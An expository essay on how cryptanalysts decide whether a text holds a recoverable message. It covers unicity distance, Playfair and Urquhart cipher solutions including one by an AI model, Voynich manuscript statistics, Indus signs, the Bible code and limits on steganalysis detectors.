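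Suppose the writer had added a key rune to each message rune, as in a Vigenère cipher. Two neighbouring ciphertext runes would then be equal exactly when the step from one key rune to the next cancels the step in the message. When English is written in these runes, even the rarest step occurs 1.82% of the time, so the ciphertext should contain at least about 236 such doubles unless the writer chose the key to suit the message. It contains only 86, which rules out a family of ciphers that people had been trying for a decade but leaves open whether the pages hold a message.

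### How long a text has to be

If a solver tries every key of a simple substitution cipher on a random string of n letters, some keys may turn the string into sensible English by chance. Shannon's unicity distance comes from estimating how many keys would do this.

The cipher has 26! keys, one for each order of the alphabet. That is about 4 × 10²⁶, or 2^88.4, so specifying a key takes 88.4 bits. There are 26ⁿ strings of n letters, or about 2^(4.7n). If English carries about 1.5 bits of information per letter, about 2^(1.5n) of those strings are sensible English, and a random string has about a 2^(−3.2n) chance of being one of them. The 3.2 bits per letter are the redundancy of English, the part of each letter that a reader could have predicted.

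Decrypting a random string with any key gives another random string. The expected number of keys that produce sensible English is therefore

2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n).

This falls to one when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters, which is the unicity distance. For any cipher, the unicity distance is the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy per letter.

| Length of random string | Expected number of keys giving sensible English |
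|---|---|
| 20 letters | about 22 million |
| 25 letters | about 340 |
| 28 letters | about 0.4 |
| 30 letters | about 1 in 190 |
| 40 letters | about 1 in 800 billion |

These are counts of keys, and a short string can have far more keys than readings. A random 20-letter string typically contains about 14 different letters. What the key does with the other twelve doesn't affect the reading, so each reading comes from 12! keys, about 479 million. An average of 22 million keys per string therefore means that most such strings have no sensible reading, while a few have a reading that hundreds of millions of keys share. Short ciphertexts of real messages are more ambiguous than random strings because their letters already repeat in an English pattern. For instance, a simple substitution of HELLO can equally well be read as HAPPY, SORRY or JELLY.

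The figure of 28 letters depends on the estimate of redundancy. Shapiro's *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* (2026) uses 3.53 bits per letter and gets 25. One coincidental solution is still likely at exactly that length, so Shapiro adds a safety margin from earlier work by James Reeds, which raises the requirement to about 31 letters. Shapiro also suggests that a margin of 50% might be a better standard.

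Finding the right key can take a longer text than confirming it. A program that knows only how often each group of three letters occurs in English can use about 1.41 bits of redundancy per letter, so by the same formula it needs at least 88.4 / 1.41, or about 63 letters. Between about 25 and 63 letters, a simple substitution usually has one right answer, which such a program can't reliably identify but a reader who knows English grammar might.

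A cipher with fewer keys needs much less text to confirm a reading. Someone wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin of an early copy of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. In the 24-letter alphabet of the time, a shift of 12 places turns this into LO: LESTER, meaning Lord Leicester, a favourite of Elizabeth I. Shapiro estimates that the chance of any shift giving a plausible word by coincidence is about one in 458,000, because there are 24⁸ (about 110 billion) strings of eight letters, perhaps 10,000 of them plausible words, and only 24 shifts to try. If the solver could have used any simple substitution, the same eight letters could have been read as an enormous number of names.

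A failed search can also be informative. A 40-letter English message in simple substitution has a sensible reading, and a random string of that length almost certainly has none. If a program that reliably solves such ciphers at that length finds nothing, its failure is good evidence that the string is not one of them. The solver can then try other ciphers with little risk of a coincidental reading. Trying a thousand kinds, each with fixed rules and a similar number of keys, adds only ten bits of freedom, and about three more letters of text offset that.

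Láng argues in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (2025) that nobody can prove that a sequence of numbers is a hoax and can't be decoded. But if every method available to a solver has failed on a text long enough for those methods to work, the failures support labeling the text as noise for that solver.

### Two messages at the limit

The Playfair cipher illustrates the uncertainty near the unicity distance. Its key is a 5 × 5 square containing the alphabet in a secret order, with I and J sharing a place. The sender encrypts two letters at a time. If they are at opposite corners of a rectangle in the square, the sender replaces them with the letters at the other two corners. Separate rules cover two letters in the same row or column. In 1977 Cipher Deavours estimated Playfair's unicity distance in English at 22.69 letters.

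Klaus Schmeh, who writes a blog about historical ciphers, set readers a series of ever shorter Playfair messages. By the end of 2019, they had solved those of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. A 24-letter message followed in January 2020 and a 22-letter one in August 2021. Solvers posted possible readings, but none was clearly right.

In *New records for Playfair solutions* (2025), Bean and Helm describe how they found both. Their program started from a key, made small changes to it, and kept those that made the output look more like English. It scored the output by how often each run of eight letters occurs in a huge collection of English text. The program solved all the older challenges fairly quickly. For the new 24-letter challenge, it produced "host emotional after Athens" and "woman said the Pacific poem", and for the new 22-letter one, "lured by some of their food".

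Later attempts gave smoother results, such as "we are creating a bold pilot" and "would everyone care for it". Some candidates turned out to be phrases that people had written. "Firm developed the brief", for example, was on an architecture magazine's website.

Bean and Helm split the letters into words in every possible way, which gave about 4 billion candidates for the 24-letter message and 1.8 billion for the 22-letter one. Most were ungrammatical, so they ranked them with a 6-terabyte table of how often sequences of up to five words occur on the web, and sent Schmeh the top million for each message. Schmeh replied that the intended reading was in the top 2,000 for the longer message and the top 5,000 for the shorter, and that both might be relevant for a spy. Bean and Helm then went through the lists by hand and settled on FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT.

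They nearly missed the first of these messages. In more than a year of trying different scoring methods, it turned up only once, with a score of 503, just above the program's cutoff of 500. When they ranked by letter sequences alone, neither message ever reached the top 50,000. The 26-letter challenge, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, came first under both of their word-based models.

The spy's 24-letter message was longer than Deavours' estimate of the unicity distance, but the right reading did not stand out, partly because about one coincidental reading is still expected at that distance and 24 letters is barely past it. The estimate also assumes ordinary English, and Schmeh had left out the articles to save space. Bean and Helm think that the version with articles, "Find the dead drops below the bridge", would have scored very highly. English without articles is less predictable, so each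 letter rules out fewer wrong keys. Over 24 letters, a loss of a third of a bit per letter multiplies the expected number of coincidental readings by 2⁸, or 256.

The ranking also depended on the scoring model's training data. When Bean and Helm used a model trained on abusive web text, obscene readings rose towards the top. A language model that simply chose the most probable English would have the same problem, and would choose one of the fluent wrong readings over the correct one, which is clumsier.

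Schmeh had the answers, so there is no doubt about these two readings. If no one had known the answers, Bean and Helm would have had thousands of candidates and no good way to choose among them. Anyone who announced "we are creating a bold pilot" would have been inventing a decoding, and so would anyone who picked the reading about dead drops on a hunch.

### The Friedmans' conditions

William and Elizebeth Friedman learned a good deal about invented decodings early in their careers at Riverbank Laboratories in Illinois, where part of their job was to evaluate ciphers that supposedly proved Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. Colombo (2026) argues that the Friedmans' criticism of these claims helped set the standards of modern codebreaking.

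The Friedmans set out two conditions that a solution must meet in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). First, the deciphered text must make sense and be grammatical in the language that the solver says it is in. Second, the system and its key must be definite and lead to only one reading, so that other people who apply them to the same text get the same result. Supporters of the Bacon theory could often satisfy the first condition, at least roughly, and the Friedmans directed most of their criticism at the second.

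Ignatius Donnelly, an American politician, had published the best-known of these solutions in 1888. He counted through the words of Shakespeare's plays from certain starting numbers, but changed those numbers and the counting rules as he went, so he could arrive at almost any word. A clergyman named Nicholson soon used Donnelly's own numbers to extract the message that "Master Will-I-am Shak'st-spurre" had written the play.

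Elizabeth Wells Gallup, who worked at Riverbank with the Friedmans, had a better system. She used a cipher that Bacon really did invent, in which a printer uses two slightly different typefaces and the pattern of typefaces in each group of five letters stands for one letter of the secret message. The Friedmans had no objection to the cipher itself, but other people couldn't reproduce the way Gallup sorted the worn and uneven type of Shakespeare's First Folio into two typefaces. Since a single letter assigned to the wrong typeface changes the message, Gallup had in effect been free to choose the text.

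Shapiro proposes measuring this kind of freedom by counting the searcher's choices as part of the key. A sixteenth-century French book on love appeared under a false name, but the first letters of the fourteen lines of a poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If there were five such poems, and the name could run down either the left or the right edge, a searcher had only ten places to look, so a coincidence is very unlikely. If the searcher could instead choose any of the first ten letters separately for each line, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to read each poem, and finding a name would mean very little.

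When the solver's choices are too vague to count, the solver can apply the same method to a text that nobody suspects of hiding anything. R. H. Winnick noticed that in three lines of Shakespeare's *Sonnets*, each letter needed for WRIOTHESLEY, the family name of a possible dedicatee, occurs twice. As Shapiro recounts, Winnick checked sonnets by other poets and found such lines about as often, but he still kept to the theory.

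Láng describes a more public version of this test. In the 1990s the journalist Michael Drosnin searched the Hebrew Bible for words whose letters are evenly spaced in the text, as every third letter of GENERALIZATION spells NAZI, and reported predictions of modern assassinations. He said that finding assassinations in *Moby-Dick* would be a serious objection. The mathematician Brendan McKay and others then found several in the novel, including those of Abraham Lincoln, Leon Trotsky and Indira Gandhi.

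Genuine ciphers don't always meet the second condition perfectly. *The Farnese letter* (Klee, 2026) describes a cardinal's letter of 1542 in whose cipher 73 stands for *d*, but 7 and 3 on their own stand for *n* and *m*. The writer left no spaces between the codes, so even a solver with the key has to decide where each one ends. The choices are limited, however, and a long letter has plenty of redundancy to settle them. Errors by the writer have a similar effect. The solution of a 340-character cipher that the Zodiac Killer sent to a newspaper contains misspellings and poor grammar, and Joachim von zur Gathen had to allow for them when estimating how long the text needed to be.

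As Láng notes, anyone can also test a proposed key to most substitution ciphers by applying it to a part of the text that the solver didn't use to find it. A correct key will make sense of that part too, while a reading made up to fit one passage usually fails to make sense of the next unless its author is allowed to adjust the rules.

### The message on the pigeon's leg

In 1982 David Martin, a homeowner in Surrey, found the bones of a wartime carrier pigeon in a chimney. A capsule on its leg held a handwritten message of 27 five-letter groups, beginning and ending with AOAKN. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, examined the message and announced in November 2012 that nobody could read it without the sender's codebook and the details of any further encryption.

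The letter counts are consistent with this. Without the repeated last group, the message has 130 letters and an index of coincidence of about 0.038, the value for evenly distributed random letters. This rules out English in a simple substitution or a transposition. A codebook with additional encryption, a one-time pad and letters chosen at random could all produce this value. GCHQ was confident that the message was real because of the form, the signature and the pigeon.

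GCHQ's verdict is a good example of a noise verdict that states its conditions. GCHQ did not deny that there was a message, and it named what a solver would need to read it. If a copy of the codebook turned up, the verdict would no longer apply, but GCHQ would not have been wrong.

Within weeks Gord Young, a Canadian with an interest in history, announced a solution. Young had inherited an artillery codebook from the First World War and said the work took 17 minutes. He read many of the letters as initials, so that AOAKN became "Artillery Observer At K Sector, Normandy". GCHQ stood by its statement and added that, without the original codebooks, nobody could verify a proposed solution either.

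Young's message sounds like something a soldier in Normandy might have sent, which helps with the Friedmans' first condition, but it fails the second. If each letter can stand for any of only ten suitable words, a group of five letters has 100,000 expansions, and the solver chooses a new one for every group. Another reader with the same codebook who didn't know Young's answer would be very unlikely to arrive at the same text. More letters don't help as they would with a fixed key, because each one adds another choice.

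### Urquhart's two poems

The Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart left two poems in the form of numbers. The shorter one, the Cyphral Distich, at the end of *Logopandecteision* (1653), has two lines of 32 numbers, beginning 5, 3, 27, 38. The Cyphral Octastich, in *The Jewel* (1652), has 285 numbers. Both were still on Schmeh's list of famous unsolved ciphers in 2019 (ScienceBlogs).

In August 2026 the testing company Vals AI asked Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by Anthropic, to find an unsolved cipher and solve it. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model had a reading of the distich after 44 minutes. It was one of many old ciphers that AI solved that year (Kitson, 2026, *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*).

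Just before the distich, *Logopandecteision* has 32 numbered petitions, and Urquhart emphasizes the number 32. The model's rule uses these petitions as the key. The first number, 5, refers to the fifth word of the first petition, which begins with O. The second number, 3, refers to the third word of the second petition, which begins with G. The first line of numbers gives O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND. The second line starts again at the first petition and finishes the prayer, asking God to give Charles supreme rule over the country. Its last word, LAND, rhymes with AND at the end of the first line.

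Earlier solvers had tried counting how often each number occurs, and the rule explains why that failed. The most common number, 5, occurs seven times and stands for six different letters, because it refers to a different petition each time.

Jaff calls the result self-verifying and points out that each line has exactly 32 letters, that the lines rhyme, and that Urquhart was a committed royalist. The letter count is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 32 numbers give 32 letters under any rule of this kind. But the rule could easily have split a word across the two lines, and it doesn't force them to rhyme.

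Most of the evidence comes from how long the text is compared with how simple the rule is. A solver could have tried other books by Urquhart, counted lines or pages instead of petitions, counted backwards, or taken last letters. A million such rules, or 20 bits of choice, is a generous allowance. The first letters of words are unevenly distributed and Urquhart's spelling is irregular, so a cautious estimate of the redundancy might be 2 bits per letter instead of 3.2. The 64 letters then provide 128 bits, so the expected number of rules that give sensible text by luck is about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. One letter depends on counting the Latin phrase *hinc inde* as a single word, which adds perhaps one more bit of choice.

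The octastich needs more allowances. *The Jewel* has 284 numbered pages, and the model's rule is that the first number picks a word on page 1, the second a word on page 2, and so on, again taking first letters. This gives eight lines that rhyme in the pattern ABABABCC, beginning GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE, followed by AMEN, SO BE IT. The model listed several problems itself:

- Of the 275 positions it counted as readable, 231 fit exactly and 44 are off by one to three words, which it put down to hyphens, ampersands and similar faults in the transcription.
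- The word IRISH comes out as IRSH.
- From position 159 onwards, every number refers to the page before the expected one.
- Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, and the model could not read them.

The reading holds up even though it adjusts 44 of the 275 positions. If a solver could move up to three words in either direction whenever it was convenient, there would be seven words to choose from each time, or 2.8 bits per letter. That is more than the 2 bits of redundancy, so such a rule could produce almost any poem. The actual adjustments are far more limited. Specifying which positions need one takes about 170 bits, and specifying the size and direction of each takes another 114. The readable letters supply about 550 bits, which leaves more than 260, and the single page shift uses only a few of those.

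In the 231 exact fits, the word is also the first on its page to begin with the required letter, which is hard to explain by luck. The decoding rule doesn't require this, but one would expect it from a man looking down each page for the next letter he needed. The pattern also holds for eight of the nine unread letters, so a run of misprinted numbers is a less likely explanation for CONERTHTO than it first appears.

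The main objection to the distich concerned the printed books. According to Láng, book ciphers are hard to confirm partly because editions differ slightly. When cryptologists repeated the published solution of a cipher from the Beale papers, a nineteenth-century treasure story, they got a much less readable text, partly because copies of the key document varied. In Urquhart's case, Vals AI had worked from an 1834 edition, but readers commenting on Schneier on Security (2026) pointed to a claim that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the distich.

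kjfriedo, a contributor to a Czech technology site, reports in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* that the rule reproduces all 64 letters from the 1834 text. The British Library copy lacks the distich, but a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland has it. The remaining question is why the printer issued two versions of the last pages, and the answer doesn't affect the reading.

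On 10 September kjfriedo also reported a partial check of the octastich, using scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow. The difficult stretch gave the same nine letters, CONERTHTO. The page shift after it also appeared, although the first letter of the shift depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines. The copy's page numbers have no gaps or repeats, so a missing page can't have caused the shift. Urquhart may have used one page twice. All 285 numbers still had to be checked against the physical book.

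David Oranchak, who led the team that solved the Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher, went through both solutions in a video and wrote on 7 November that they appear to be correct. For the nine letters the model had left blank, one commenter proposed that CONERTH is an old spelling of a family name, which would make the line read "and Conerth to this usurp'd authoritie". That reading relies on a spelling chosen to fit, and nine letters are too few to test it.

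## Texts with regular structure that may mean nothing

Urquhart's numbers turned out to contain a prayer and a poem, but a text can look just as deliberate and contain no message. Graphic designers fill unfinished layouts with "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", a passage of Cicero too garbled to make sense. It is still far from random, because it has the letter frequencies, word lengths and recurring endings of Latin.

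People know that lorem ipsum has no message because they know where it came from. For texts of unknown origin, researchers hope that some kinds of structure appear only where there is a message. They have proposed several, and have looked for many of them in the Voynich manuscript.

The Voynich manuscript has 240 pages of parchment, carbon-dated to the early fifteenth century. It contains about 38,000 words in a script of its own (Live Science, *Undeciphered Voynich manuscript may have been bound out of order, study finds*, October 2026). Drawings of unidentifiable plants, zodiac diagrams and bathing women accompany the text. Lisa Fagin Davis, a medievalist who has studied it for years, says in Lee's *No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript* (2026) that it could be "a code, a lost language, nonsense, or something else entirely". Researchers transcribe the characters into Latin letters,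 which gives words such as *daiin*, *chedy* and *qokeedy*.

### Words that cluster

In a cookery book, "yeast" turns up mostly in the chapter on bread, while "the" turns up everywhere. Montemurro and Zanette (2013), in *Keywords and Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, looked for words that behave like "yeast". They cut the text into equal parts and calculated, for each word,

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j,

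where p_j is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in part j. Suppose there are eight parts and a word occurs eight times. One occurrence in each part gives H = 3 bits, and all eight in the same part gives zero. If someone shuffles all the words of the text, H comes to about 2.2 bits on average, because chance alone causes some bunching. The word's score is the shuffled value minus the real one, so a word that occurs in only one part scores about 2.2 bits. Montemurro and Zanette weighted each score by the word's frequency and added them up.

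The total depends on the size of the parts. For Darwin in English, Augustine in Latin and Sima Qian in Chinese, it was highest with parts of roughly 600 to 800 words. The manuscript's total peaked at 807 words and was slightly higher than the English text's. Fortran code and yeast DNA peaked at clearly different sizes. Montemurro and Zanette concluded that the manuscript probably contains a genuine message.

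They measured how much the vocabulary changes from one part of the book to another. The shuffled texts show that the changes are not due to chance, but they could come from a drift in the writer's habits as well as from a change of subject. The study compared the book with languages, a computer program and a genome, but not with nonsense that a person had made up. Amancio and colleagues (2013), in *Probing the statistical properties of unknown texts*, found the manuscript closer to natural languages than to shuffled text, which also leaves open whether someone made it up as nonsense.

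Montemurro and Zanette found that the words with the most similar distributions in the Voynich manuscript also tend to look alike, such as *chedy* and *shedy*, or *chol* and *chor*. They compare this to Chinese and Egyptian writing, where the form of a word can reflect its meaning. The pattern would be surprising in an alphabetic script, where words like "yeast" and "oven" appear in the same passages without being spelled alike. A writer who invented words by altering ones already on the page would produce the pattern without intending to.

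Davis identified five scribes in the Voynich manuscript from the handwriting. In *Topic Modeling in the Voynich Manuscript*, Sterneck, Polish and Bowern (2021) grouped the pages by vocabulary and found that the groups matched a combination of the scribe and the subject of the drawings. They took this as evidence that the text has meaning. But the scribe and the subject often change together, so it is hard to tell which one the vocabulary follows.

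### The same patterns without a message

In 2004 Gordon Rugg, of Keele University, proposed a way to write a book like the Voynich manuscript without any message. The hoaxer draws up a large table of word beginnings, middles and endings, then lays a card with three holes over it. The holes show one complete word, and sliding the card gives the next. Rugg was thinking of the Cardan grille, a sixteenth-century cipher tool invented after the manuscript's parchment was made, although a simple card with holes could have been made earlier. Montemurro and Zanette objected that nobody had shown quantitatively that the method reproduces the manuscript's statistics. In 2016 Rugg and Gavin Taylor responded with table-generated text that shared several of those statistics.

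Timm (2014) proposed a simpler method in *How the Voynich Manuscript was created*. The writer picks a word already in the text, changes a character or two, and writes down the result, so *qokeedy* might lead to *qokeey* and then to *okeey*. Timm and Andreas Schinner call this self-citation and later turned it into a program.

Self-citation also weakens an argument from Zipf's law. In many languages, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. The manuscript's words roughly follow this rule. Montemurro and Zanette point out that nobody discovered the law until centuries after the manuscript's date, but a hoaxer could have produced this pattern without knowing the law. Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that a similar distribution arises when a writer repeats earlier words in proportion to how often they have already occurred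 and occasionally adds a new one.

*The Application of Latent Semantic Analysis to the Voynich Manuscript*, by Colin Layfield and Davis (2026), provides the most useful comparison because it includes the output of Timm and Schinner's program. Layfield and Davis cut each text into blocks of 20, 30 or 40 words. Latent semantic analysis gives two blocks a high similarity score if they use the same words, or words that tend to occur in the same surroundings. In a coherent text, neighbouring blocks should be more alike in the original order than after shuffling. This held for all five known texts, including *Animal Farm* and Dante's *Inferno*, and for the manuscript. It also held for the program's output, whose pattern was very similar to the manuscript's, but with higher scores.

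So the coherence score can't be used to distinguish a book about plants from the output of a copying program. Layfield and Davis acknowledge this problem but offer other evidence. The manuscript has two varieties of vocabulary, known as Language A and Language B. The average similarity between neighbouring stretches of text is 0.483, but it falls to 0.206 where a scribe using one variety takes over from a scribe using the other. They argue that the change should be gradual if the text had drifted as the writer copied. They also found that some sections are much more coherent than others, a difference the copying program doesn't reproduce.

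This counts against the program as it stands, but less against copying in general. One scribe wrote everything in Language A and four others wrote everything in Language B, so a sharp break could be a change of scribe. Timm and Schinner also think the original page order was different, with other sections in between. Davis and Layfield themselves now argue that the pages are in the wrong order, which makes an abrupt change between pages that are now adjacent weaker evidence.

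People can also write nonsense without a procedure. Daniel Gaskell and Claire Bowern, who also co-wrote the topic study, asked volunteers to write nonsense and reported in 2022 that the results resembled the Voynich manuscript in many of its statistics. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the similarities prove nothing, and that random or purely algorithmic models fail to reproduce the manuscript's consistency at several levels. The first objection is fair, but the second doesn't apply to the volunteers, who weren't following a random or algorithmic procedure.

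### A cipher that fits as well

In November 2025 the science journalist Michael Greshko published the Naibbe cipher, which turns Latin or Italian into text that resembles the Voynich manuscript's. The cipher is named after a fourteenth-century card game, and a patient person could have used it with medieval equipment. As Live Science's *Mysterious Voynich manuscript may be a cipher, a new study suggests* describes, the user first throws a die to decide where to break the message into pieces of one or two letters. Drawing a card then selects one of several tables, which gives an invented word for each piece. Someone with the tables can turn the words back into letters.

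Greshko told The Art Newspaper (2026) that the words match the structures, lengths and frequencies in portions of the manuscript. Greshko designed the tables to produce this match, so it is not evidence that a fifteenth-century scribe did anything similar. The study's abstract, quoted in part on Schneier on Security, makes the more modest claim that the cipher hypothesis "remains viable". That much seems right, because the cipher is a counterexample to the argument that these word patterns rule out enciphered Latin.

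The cipher is less good at explaining the runs of near-identical words, which copying explains best. The die and the cards determine most of the choices, so nothing in the procedure makes a word more likely to resemble the one before it. A supporter of the cipher theory would have to explain the runs by some further rule, or by a scribe who tired of drawing cards and kept using the same table.

### Pages in the wrong order

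Davis and Layfield's second paper of 2026 is about the binding. A sheet of parchment folded once makes four pages. Medieval bookbinders normally nested several folded sheets inside one another, so the two inner pages of an outer sheet ended up far apart. Davis and Layfield found that these inner pages often have unusually similar vocabulary, and proposed that the makers had meant the sheets to be stacked one after another instead of nested. Lee reports that some drawings run into the fold and continue on the other half of the same sheet, though other pages are now bound between the two halves.

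Even if the pages are out of order, that would not explain why nobody can read the book. Each page has about 160 words, and a single page from an English novel can still be read on its own. The wrong order would obscure the argument of a chapter, or prevent someone from solving a cipher whose key continues from page to page, but a simple cipher or an unknown language should be as easy to decipher from one page as from the whole book.

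In *The Singulion and the Sequence*, Timm (2026) accepts that the similarity is real but sees no need for meaning to explain it. If a scribe finishes each sheet before starting the next, copying and altering words along the way, the pages of a sheet will resemble each other. In one gathering of the plant section, the inner pages of a sheet scored 0.448 for similarity, while facing pages in the present binding scored 0.166. If each page describes a different plant, as Davis and Layfield suggest, both scores should be low. Timm also notes that the character transcribed as *m* is frequent on all four pages of some sheets and absent from neighbouring ones. This looks more like a writing habit than an effect of subject matter, though scribes copying a meaningful text can change their spelling habits too.

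In a forum discussion of the review, Davis agreed that the similarity scores from the plant section do not support the stacking theory on their own. The case for stacking in that section rests on the drawings and on other parts of the manuscript. The drawings are good evidence about how the book was made, but they don't bear on whether the words mean anything.

The case for a fabrication has a similar weakness. In *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, rba (2026) calls the book an "elaborate, extended medieval doodle" and compares it to Piltdown Man, the fake human ancestor "discovered" in England in 1912. But rba acknowledges that the evidence falls short of modern standards for proving fraud. Proof may be harder to find than it was for Piltdown Man, because scientists could test those bones and find that they didn't belong together, whereas the manuscript's parchment and ink would be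 just as genuine if the words meant nothing.

### Is it writing at all?

The people of the Indus valley, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, left thousands of short inscriptions more than 4,000 years ago, mostly on seals. The inscriptions average about five signs. Most scholars had assumed the inscriptions were writing, until Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004) that the signs were emblems, perhaps of gods, families or offices. They pointed out that the longest inscription on a single surface has only 17 signs, and that many signs occur just once.

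Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in *Science* in 2009 with a measure called conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next sign when the current one is known:

H(Y given X) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y given x),

where x is the current sign, y the next, and the sum covers all pairs. If every sign always has the same successor, the value is zero. If any of N signs can follow with equal probability, it is log₂ N. Languages fall in between. In English, for example, a Q almost guarantees a U, but an E could lead to nearly anything. Rao and colleagues found that the Indus signs fell in the same middle range as Sumerian, Tamil and English, and took this as evidence for language.

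The trouble is that the middle range is very easy to reach. Take a loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. One throw has no effect on the next, so the conditional entropy is just the entropy of a single throw,

0.5 × log₂ 2 + 5 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 ≈ 2.16 bits.

A fair die would give 2.58 bits, and a die that always shows six would give zero. The loaded die therefore falls between order and disorder, even though its throws are independent of one another and have no grammar.

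In 2010 Sproat criticized how Rao and colleagues had represented systems that are not language. They had used two artificial sets of signs, one in a completely rigid order and the other in a completely random one, and few real emblem systems are like either. In 2014 Sproat tested real ones, including totem poles, the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, and weather forecast icons, and found that conditional entropy did not separate them from writing. Two other measures, one of them based on how signs repeat, separated them better, and both grouped the Indus signs with the emblems. That result isn't decisive either, because a five-sign inscription has little room for repetition whether or not it is writing.

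Rao and colleagues said they had offered conditional entropy only as one piece of evidence among several, not as proof. But if nearly all writing and most emblem systems fall in the middle range, a value in that range is very weak evidence of writing.

Even a perfect test for writing would not show whether an input is noise, because symbols can convey a message without being language. A row of weather icons showing sun, sun, cloud and rain is not language, but it gives a forecast. If Farmer, Sproat and Witzel are right, the Indus seals also conveyed information without being writing, such as who owned the goods.

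### Finding messages in Genesis

The dispute over the "Bible code" concerns a text that everyone agrees has a meaning. Drosnin's predictions of assassinations, which McKay matched in *Moby-Dick*, grew out of a more careful 1994 study in *Statistical Science* by Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg. They searched the Hebrew text of Genesis for the names and the birth or death dates of 32 famous rabbis, spelled out in evenly spaced letters, and measured how close the names lay to the matching dates.

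To test whether the closeness could be luck, they randomly reassigned the dates to the rabbis 999,999 times. Only a handful of these assignments did better than the correct one. After allowing for the four versions of the statistic they had tried, they reported a p-value of 0.000016. The reviewers could not find the flaw, and the journal presented the paper as a puzzle.

The random reassignments test only one list of names and dates, so they don't account for other lists that someone might have used. A rabbi may be known by a first name, a title, an acronym or the name of a book, each with more than one spelling, and there are several ways to write a Hebrew date. A p-value of 0.000016 is about 16 bits of evidence. With just one optional name for each of the 32 rabbis, there would be 2³² possible lists. These lists overlap heavily, so the freedom to choose among them offsets less than 32 bits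 of evidence, but it is unclear whether it offsets 16.

Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai showed in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999) that the choice of names can produce such a result. They drew up another list of names for the same rabbis, making choices they considered about as defensible as the originals, and got an equally impressive result in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. They also varied small details of the original method, such as how distance was measured. Most of the changes weakened the result in Genesis, as one would expect if someone had adjusted the details to suit the data. Witztum and his colleagues denied this and said that an outside scholar had supplied the names. But when McKay's team had another specialist prepare a fresh list, the effect did not appear.

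The Friedmans' objection to Donnelly also applies here, except that the freedom came before the calculation, where a p-value could not detect it. Genesis does have a recoverable message about the Creation and the Flood, but that is not evidence for one about rabbis.

### Why these texts make bad labels

The Voynich manuscript is not a safe example of text that looks meaningful but isn't, because nobody knows whether it contains a message. The same was true of Urquhart's distich until August 2026. Before then, a tester could have labeled its 64 numbers as noise because generations of solvers had failed to decipher them, and a model that found the prayer they encode would have been marked wrong.

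The manuscript can't serve as a known example of a message either. The evidence does support calling it noise for today's solvers. But a model may give that verdict without examining the text, since a model that has read about *qokeedy* online can repeat the usual opinion.

Some texts that look a good deal like the Voynich manuscript can be labeled with certainty as containing a message or not. The output of Timm and Schinner's program contains no message, because the program had none to encode. A Latin letter encrypted with the Naibbe cipher contains a message that anyone with Greshko's tables can recover.

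## Detecting hidden data without reading it

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. A page written in the Naibbe cipher looks like it contains a message, but a holiday photograph with a letter hidden in its data looks like an ordinary photograph. Steganalysis is the practice of testing whether an ordinary-looking file has data hidden in it.

Before trying to read anything, a steganalyst decides whether a file is an ordinary photograph or one that someone has altered to carry data. Hiding data changes some of the numbers that make up the image. The eye can't see these changes, but they may shift the image's statistics slightly. A detector turns those statistics into a score and flags the file if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

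Detecting hidden data and decoding it are separate abilities. People who hide data usually protect it with a password, so a detector may correctly flag an image that nobody without the password can read. A recipient with the password can extract a message even from an image that no detector would flag. A flag is therefore evidence that a message exists, but not that it is recoverable. A solver without the password could correctly give a noise verdict on a flagged file, just as a solver without the pad could on EQNVZ. A more helpful reply would also mention the flag.

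### A limit on every detector

A detector that never flags anything has no false alarms, but it misses every message. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin worked out how much better than this any detector could do. Write P_C(x) for the probability of a particular file x among ordinary files, and P_S(x) for its probability among altered ones. The relative entropy between the two is

ε = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

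where the sum covers all possible files. The logarithm measures how much more typical x is of ordinary files than of altered ones, and ε is its average over ordinary files. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and ε is zero.

A detector reduces each file to a yes or a no. Processing data can't increase relative entropy, so the detector's answers for the two kinds of file can differ by at most ε. If α is the false alarm rate and β the miss rate, this means

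α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

With no false alarms, α is zero and the first term disappears. That leaves log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so

β ≥ 2^(−ε).

Suppose a feature never occurs in ordinary files but occurs in half of the altered ones, and the two kinds are otherwise the same. Each ordinary file is then twice as probable under P_C as under P_S, so ε = log₂ 2 = 1, and a detector with no false alarms must miss at least half of the altered files. A detector that flags every file with the feature, and no others, misses exactly half.

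When ε is 0.1, a detector without false alarms misses at least 93% of altered files. Allowing 1% false alarms raises the maximum hit rate only to about 10%. When ε is zero, the inequality holds only if α equals 1 − β, so the detector flags the same share of ordinary and altered files and does no better than flagging at random. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas a test with enough computing power could recognise pseudorandom output. The case where ε is zero is the counterpart of Shannon's perfect secrecy, but it hides the existence of a message instead of its content.

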